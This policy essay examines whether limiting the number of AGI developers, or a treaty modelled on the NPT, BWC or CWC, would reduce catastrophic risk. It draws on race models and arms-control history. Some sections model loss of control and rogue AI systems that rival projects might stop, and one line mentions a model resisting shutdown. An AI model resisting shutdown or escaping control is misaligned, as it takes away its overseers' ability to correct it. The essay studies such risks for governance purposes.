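*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to wait or deploy, and even an enormous danger gives nobody a reason to wait. This makes sense if each player expects someone else to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but not if waiting would make the catastrophe less likely, for example because rivals would wait too. A treaty would be one way to get rivals to wait.

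### The most optimistic builder decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that trouble can arise even among people who care only about the common good and not about winning a race. Suppose several such people could each take a step that would affect everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Their errors are random, with no bias towards optimism. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one of them wrongly judges it to be beneficial.

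One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

The formula for independent failures also applies here, with p now the chance that a given person wrongly approves a harmful step. Suppose the step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the errors people make in estimating it. One person deciding alone approves it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person approves it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

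AGI is in some ways a worse case because its builders expect to profit, so their errors probably favor building it. They are also self-selected, since people who think AGI is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out a similar problem with a vote among those able to act, which leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but decided against it.

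The curse is a better argument for deciding together than for having fewer projects. In the example above, if there were only five builders and each decided alone, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one went ahead. If the five followed a majority vote, the chance would fall to about 3%. American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for the research.

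The same problem can also work against a treaty. If every signatory must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic government can block an agreement that all the others rightly want.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the argument with a concession from the original paper, that dissidents acting against the prevailing view have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance was useful. A stronger answer here seems to be that people can usually recover from a mistaken leak, even a damaging one, but might not recover from losing control of an AGI.

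### Can rivals protect each other?

The main safety argument for having several projects is redundancy. Bengio uses this argument to support his network of laboratories, but it applies to companies too.

Suppose the other projects stop a rogue system with probability d. The risk becomes

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (1 − d)

With p at 5%, two projects are as safe as one if each can stop the other's rogue system about 49% of the time. Five projects need a success rate of 78%, and ten need 88%. Roughly, n projects must stop all but one in n rogue systems. Redundancy is therefore a reasonable argument for a second project, but it gets weaker as projects are added and is poor by the tenth.

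The argument from redundancy and the reply that failures are correlated also weaken each other, so a defender of many projects can use either but not both at full strength. If all projects share the same flaws, extra ones add little risk, but they also offer little protection, because the systems that should stop a rogue one may fail as well. If their flaws differ, the projects can protect each other, but each adds a separate chance of failure.

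Rivals might instead reduce the risk by learning from one another's failures. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes. For this to work with AGI, early failures must be small enough to survive and public enough to study, and neither is certain. Nobody could learn from an unrecoverable failure, and a company that has just lost control of a system may well want to hide it from customers and competitors. A single project would also learn from its own smaller failures, so extra projects would mainly add a wider variety of failures to learn from.

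Competition can reward safety as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset the pressure to cut corners. Customers punish some defects, such as bad code, which they can often recognize, but they have no easy way to tell whether a model would resist a shutdown.

### A clear leader or a close race

In the 2013 model with public information, the winner's precautions depend entirely on its lead. At e = 1, a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves 90%. A newcomer can make the race much more dangerous if it comes a close second or narrowly overtakes the leader, but it changes nothing if it joins at the back. On this view, a treaty that shut down the ten weakest developers would not affect the race, while shutting down the runner-up could slow it a great deal.

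But a clear lead can be dangerous too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard holds back and a clear lead is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with cruder technology, it will gamble on deploying early. The leader may then hurry to end the race first. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then reach the same performance more safely.

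When the model is extended to three states, a single leader is safest if hostility is low or the laggards are weak, while a three-way tie is safest if hostility is high and the laggards are capable. Helping a competitor catch up can therefore raise or lower the risk.

The United States and China look like the dangerous case. China is close enough behind to have a real chance of winning, and the two governments distrust each other. A non-proliferation regime confining AGI to American companies could produce the desperate laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a deal in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper finds that when technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

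### One Western project or several

Cutting the number of projects may also fail to slow the race. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examines a drastic version of this, merging all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because teams inside the merged project could still compete and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Separate companies might also push one another towards safety by examining rivals' systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

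The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could widen the American lead and give the United States time to slow down later. But bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could shrink the lead, and China might respond by centralising its own development. The project would also be hard to pause at the crucial moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

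It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a far more tempting target. Forethought thinks the project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them.

The paper tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, and that it probably would not reduce the risk of AI takeover significantly. The paper estimates the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10%, lower than many other estimates, and acknowledges that the risk of takeover could outweigh the risk from concentrated power. It also argues that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

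The note is stronger evidence against a merger than against a treaty. Many of its doubts are about China staying outside the merger and speeding up, but a treaty that China had signed would limit Chinese projects too.

### Which projects add the most risk

Some projects are surely more dangerous than others, but the simple formula assigns them all the same risk. Suppose four projects each have a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, more reckless project has a 20% risk. The combined risk is 35%. Closing the reckless project lowers it to 19%, while closing one of the others lowers it only to 31%.

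A newcomer could lower the total risk by making the other projects safer. If a careful sixth project, with a 1% risk, joins five that each have a 5% risk, the total rises from 22.6% to 23.4%. But if its safety research also cuts the others' risk from 5% to 4.5%, the total falls to 21.4%. This is the best argument for a new builder such as Bengio's LawZero. The argument holds only if rivals adopt the research and the newcomer doesn't make them hurry.

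The risk from an additional project also depends on whether projects behind the frontier are dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a developer in tenth place adds none. If instead every AGI is dangerous, that developer adds its full share of risk when it builds one, unless earlier AGIs have given people good defences by then. The formula for independent failures assumes they have not.

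Closing a project also frees its chips and staff, which the remaining laboratories would probably buy and hire. That would weaken the benefit of closing the project, though not necessarily cancel it. Gan instead assumes that each laboratory has its own computing power, which leaves the race when the laboratory does. In work by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, which Gan cites, the industry's total resources stay fixed, and dividing them among more firms still shifts effort towards speed.

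If loss of control is the only concern, an extra project probably raises the risk in most circumstances, especially if it is a close rival of the leader or unusually careless. The size of the increase is unknown, because the estimates come from models with assumed inputs, not from measurements of real AI races. Capping the number of projects is also a crude way to reduce the risk, since the remaining projects can still race. In Gan's scenario, three laboratories under a common speed limit are far safer than two without one.

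## What did the nuclear and biological weapons treaties achieve?

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up nuclear weapons if every other country agreed not to build them. Bernard Baruch, who presented the offer to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear operations, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

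The plan built on a report by a State Department panel whose members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The panel thought inspection alone would fail. Enrichment plants, which concentrate the uranium-235 that sustains a chain reaction, can supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. International ownership would remove the guesswork, because any country running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

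Baruch insisted on swift punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to escape it. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

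Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required Moscow to halt its bomb programme and admit foreign managers while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required Washington to destroy its bombs with no means of checking that Moscow had stopped its programme. Historians still disagree about whether better terms could have worked. It seems unlikely, since Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and had ordered a crash programme soon after Hiroshima.

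### The NPT bargain, article by article

The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, was much less ambitious, since it let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number at five. Neither wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany, for example. The United States had asked the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb in 1946, and by 1968 the two rivals were together asking other countries to do so. Bengio's suggestion that the United States and China jointly keep third parties from turning AI into a weapon follows the 1968 pattern.

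The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons, unless the members amended the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so in practice no other country can gain that status.

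Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or accept nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all of them let inspectors into selected facilities. The article also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to non-nuclear states for peaceful use unless the material comes under safeguards.

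In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. This offer was attractive in 1968, when many governments expected nuclear power to be cheap and plentiful. But it also left a large gap, because a non-nuclear state may legally enrich uranium or separate plutonium, as Japan does, and so come fairly close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

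Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and no limit on warheads. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that members must conclude these negotiations, not merely hold them, but nobody can make the nuclear-weapon states comply.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it must explain its reasons to the Security Council. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, and in May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more durable but took away the non-nuclear states' best bargaining tool, the threat to let it lapse unless the nuclear-weapon states disarmed.

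### How the inspectors count

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility, starting, for a new plant, as soon as it decides to build. The plant's operator keeps records of everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors then compare the records with the state's reports, count items, weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras to watch the plant between visits. At the end of each accounting period, they work out

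material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but it rarely is at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because no measurement is perfect. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 0.1%, 8 kg could disappear without showing up in the accounts.

Inspectors most want to detect a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which needs more work before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

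Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, reports that these figures are commonly taken to be enough material for one Nagasaki-type bomb. A skilled designer may need far less. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

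Inspectors also have to detect a theft in time. The glossary estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, pure compounds in one to three weeks, and spent reactor fuel in one to three months. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the standard detection goals as one month for fresh bomb-usable material, three months if it is in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. So a well-prepared state with a stock of metal might finish the components before inspectors noticed the metal was missing. Safeguards give much better warning about a country that has only reactor fuel.

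An audit of declared material also reveals little about undeclared material. Iraq, a member of the NPT since 1969, was secretly enriching uranium in the 1980s, partly at a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began working on ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

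States that adopt the protocol give the IAEA more information, including on nuclear-related research and imports, and let inspectors visit undeclared sites. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used this kind of access at three such sites in Iran and found particles of man-made uranium.

The protocol is voluntary, however. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had adopted it by the end of 2024. For 75 of those, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared. A later EU statement gives the same total of 75, with evaluations unfinished for another 63. Ruling out a secret programme takes a long time even with wider access, so an unfinished evaluation doesn't mean that a country is hiding something.

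### Controlling the suppliers

Suppliers can refuse to sell parts for a nuclear plant that inspectors have no power to block. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and in 1978 published common rules for nuclear exports. They agreed to sell listed items only under safeguards and to be especially cautious about technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

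Iraq had also bought much of its equipment abroad, often ordinary industrial goods such as machine tools. In 1992 the group therefore extended its export controls to items with both nuclear and civilian uses. It also began requiring most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on the imported item.

The group's rules are not legally binding, and each government runs its own licensing. The rules still make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, because only a few companies can make some of the parts. But members can waive the rules for a country they want as a partner. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India, which kept its nuclear weapons but got much of what the NPT offers countries that give them up, including access to imported reactors and fuel.

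### The record since 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

| Country | First nuclear test | Position under the NPT |
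|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
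| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Israel probably had a bomb by 1967, so six countries already had nuclear weapons when the NPT came into force in 1970. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built bombs since then, and South Africa has dismantled its own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

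The comparison with Kennedy's number makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to stress the worst case because he was trying to win support for a nuclear test ban. The treaty's record among its own members is more impressive. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb. Iraq and Libya both tried and failed, although war ended Iraq's programme and Libya gave up its own in 2003 under pressure from the United States and Britain.

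Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they broke no promise under it. Their absence shows that a treaty with nearly universal membership can still leave out the countries that most want the weapon. Such countries can also endanger the rest of the regime. Abdul Qadir Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch engineering firm, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all NPT members at the time.

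South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs in secret while outside the NPT, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule. The treaty probably had little influence on his decision, but it gave South Africa an accepted way to prove that it had disarmed. It joined in 1991, and inspectors checked its records and stocks of uranium.

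Inspectors did their job in North Korea, but that did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and made a deal with Washington the following year. The deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the treaty and that one more day's notice was sufficient. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

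### How much credit the treaty deserves

Many of the countries that could most easily have built nuclear weapons had reasons besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection if they tried to build one. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have supplied a weapons programme. The historian Francis Gavin argues that American pressure, through alliances, sanctions and sometimes threats of force, prevented much of the proliferation that people credit the treaty with preventing.

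The cost and risk of a bomb programme also put countries off. A programme needs large plants and hundreds of specialists, and it can bring sanctions or an attack before it produces a weapon. Sweden had the skills and did serious research, but it dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Libya had plenty of money and bought centrifuge parts from Khan, but never came close to a bomb.

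Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign a treaty against them, so their good behaviour afterwards proves little about the treaty's effect. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence, but no statistical method can fully recover what a government would have done without the treaty.

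Alliances and the treaty also reinforced each other. West Germany could safely sign because the United States protected it, and its signature reassured neighbours who might otherwise have wanted bombs. American officials could press South Korea more easily when they could point to a rule that applied to nearly everyone. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation. That seems fair if "central" does not mean "sufficient". The treaty probably mattered least for American allies and most for the many countries that were mildly interested in a bomb and wanted to know that their neighbours would not build one.

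### The nuclear regime in 2026

The disarmament half of the bargain is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal, which SIPRI puts at around 620 warheads. In March, France announced that it would also build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

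The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000, and Russia and the United States continue to dismantle old ones. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for military use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to 9,745.

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence in the draft stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear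 facilities.

The failure was about disarmament as well as Iran. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agree on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had been cut by the fourth revision, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

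The treaty remains in force, with 191 parties by the UN's count, and its members are still bound by it without an agreed conference document. A larger danger is that countries will leave. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, and on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawing from the NPT, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

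Safeguards can give early warning only while the state lets inspectors in. The IAEA (2026) reports that it has been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If all of it is 60% uranium-235, the highest level in the stockpile, it amounts to more than ten significant quantities. Iran has told the agency that normal inspections cannot resume while it is under American military threat, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

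### The biological ban

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Unlike the NPT, it has the same rules for all members. None may develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and those that had them had to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use within nine months.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to put in bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden germs, it also covers germs that scientists have yet to discover or create. The drawback is that anthrax kept for vaccine research looks the same as anthrax kept for weapons.

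The convention also has no inspectors or other independent body to check on its 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many don't. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, along with the United States and Britain, but it violated it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that helped turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western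 governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but there were no inspectors to confirm this. Inspections might have removed one excuse for the Soviet programme and made it harder to hide.

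South Africa, a much smaller state, also cheated. It ratified the BWC in 1975 and later ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast. Researchers estimate in Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026) that the programme had about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height. A programme of that size would be hard to find even with inspectors.

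In the 1990s BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed, leaving the BWC without any verification. American officials argued that the visits would rarely catch cheating, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Supporters answered that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.

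The members started again in 2022 with a working group on strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus, which allowed a single country to undo much of the year's progress on the last evening of a session in December 2024. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text at least informally by the end of August 2026. The final session opens on 7 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the process could collapse if that session fails.

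Even if the negotiations succeed, the BWC would still have no inspectorate. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but its section on verification deals mostly with what future talks might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as one of the hardest remaining disputes. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales. The NPT's members have had a similar dispute over Article IV.

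Richard Guthrie judges the convention more favourably in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). He points out that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, as many had feared they would, and gives the BWC much of the credit. The ban probably strengthened the widespread revulsion against using disease as a weapon. But biological weapons are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker's own troops, so many armies might have avoided them anyway. And without inspectors, nobody can be sure how many countries have avoided them.

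### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, also imposes a complete ban based on purpose, but it has an inspectorate in The Hague. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. They also declare civilian plants that make or use certain listed chemicals, and inspectors visit a sample of these each year. A country may hold the most dangerous listed chemicals only for research, medical or protective purposes, and no more than one tonne of them in total.

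Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours, so no single country has a veto. This is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have been reluctant to formally accuse another state because inspectors might find nothing or the accused state might demand an inspection in return.

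The CWC's main success is that its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The CWC also dealt with the problem of who would disarm first, which had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. All the members with chemical weapons had to destroy them in stages under the same inspections, so none had to disarm completely on trust.

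Undeclared weapons have been a much bigger problem. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its air force used sarin again in 2017. In March 2018 a Russian nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, less than six months after inspectors had certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Inspectors did identify the chemicals used in the 2017 and 2018 attacks, which made official denials less believable. The BWC has no organisation that could do the same for a suspected biological attack.

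### A ban or a bargain

These treaties provide two models for an AGI regime. The BWC and CWC each ban a class of weapons completely, and a worldwide prohibition on AGI would follow that model. The NPT is a bargain between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that do not, and a rule that confined AGI to a few approved countries would be closer to that.

A ban that covers every state is easier to defend as fair, and it avoids arguments over which states may keep the weapons. It can also be simpler to police. Under the CWC, any chemical weapon that inspectors find is either evidence of a breach or due for destruction, whereas under the NPT a nuclear weapon may be legal, depending on which state owns it.

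The bargain requires less of the most powerful countries, so they are more likely to join. It also gives them a selfish reason to enforce it, because every new nuclear state reduces their advantage. But the non-nuclear states have been waiting for disarmament since 1970, and their resentment makes the regime harder to repair.

Whether a treaty bans a weapon for all its members or only for some does not determine how good its inspections will be. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both ban weapons for all members, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has routine inspections, which the biological treaty lacks, but applies them fully only to members without nuclear weapons.

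The great powers have accepted complete bans only on weapons they thought they could do without. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after advisers told him they had little military value, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal to deter attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons in 1990, as the Cold War was ending. No nuclear-armed country has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. So the precedents for a universal ban are weakest for the technologies that powerful governments value most, and many of those governments now count AGI among them.

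## Is AGI enough like a weapon for the comparison to hold?

Analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Nuclear politics scholar Rebecca Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison has long-standing critics. Afina and Lewis complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that it was distorting the debate about regulation.

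The table below compares AGI with nuclear and biological weapons on seven properties that affect how well a treaty could work.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No: most of the germs occur in nature, and ordinary laboratories can grow them | Partly: many advanced chips to train it, fewer to run it |
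| Ease of copying | Hard: every bomb needs its own material | Easy: germs multiply by themselves | Very easy: anyone with the weights can copy them like any other file |
| Who builds it | States | Mostly states, occasionally small groups | Mostly companies |
| Civilian value | Moderate: power and medicine, but not from the bomb | High for biology in general, none for the weapon | Very high, and from the same system |
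| Danger shown in public | Yes, in 1945 | Partly, in leaks and small attacks | Not on a large scale |
| Can the holder control it? | Mostly, despite accidents and near misses | Poorly if the disease is contagious | Unknown |
| Clear line between having it and not | Fairly clear: a test explosion | No: it depends on purpose | No |

Like a nuclear weapon, AGI is hard to make for the first time, but once made, it could spread more easily than nuclear weapons do.

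### Hard to make, easy to copy

A thief who copies an AGI's weights, unlike one who steals a nuclear bomb, can run as many copies as they have chips for, and the owner may not notice the theft. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that other countries are likely to notice when a state moves reactors or centrifuges, but that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly.

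Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that computing power, rather than models, is the United States' most significant advantage in AI for now. A few countries control the supply of chips. CyberScoop suggests that these countries' improvised export restrictions show how governments might limit the spread of AI models, and that an international body might one day take over that role.

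Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places, while people can copy technical knowledge without limit. They also doubt that chips will limit the most advanced models for long if training with more compute stops producing breakthroughs.

Their contrast is slightly overstated. Natural uranium is about as common as tin, but enriching it is difficult, so nuclear controls also depend on an industrial process that few countries have mastered. The bigger difference is that a laboratory can reuse the same chips to train one model after another, and each year it needs fewer of them to reach a given level of capability. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but their savings have been far smaller.

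Controls on chips could keep a country from training its own AGI for some years, but they would do much less to stop a finished one from spreading. The nuclear regime can survive the theft of a bomb design because a country that obtains the design still needs fissile material. If someone published an AGI's weights, an AGI regime would immediately fail everywhere with enough chips to run the model.

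### One system for work and for war

The NPT could offer non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear science in return for giving up the bomb, because a power station and a bomb are different objects. According to CyberScoop, this help is a big reason why most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA. The bargain would be harder to copy in an AGI treaty because the same model could design both drugs and nerve agents, so a government couldn't share the useful capability without also sharing the dangerous one.

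A treaty could still let countries share weaker AI, but how much they could share depends on whether it bans AGI or only ASI. If it banned only ASI, companies could keep selling nearly everything they sell today, and people could spend many years finding better ways to use it. A ban on AGI would give up more, since investors are paying for AI that can do most office jobs. Many more people would also lose out than under a ban on nuclear power. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that anyone can use AI tools, but not everyone has access to civilian nuclear technology.

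Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* rejects the comparison with weapons altogether. It treats AGI as an information technology and recommends studying how states controlled, or failed to control, earlier ones. One discouraging example is encryption. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, but the program PGP spread around the world soon after its release in 1991, and the government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. However, PGP ran on a home computer, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. The encryption example is therefore more useful for predicting what happens after a model leaks than for judging whether governments could prevent its training.

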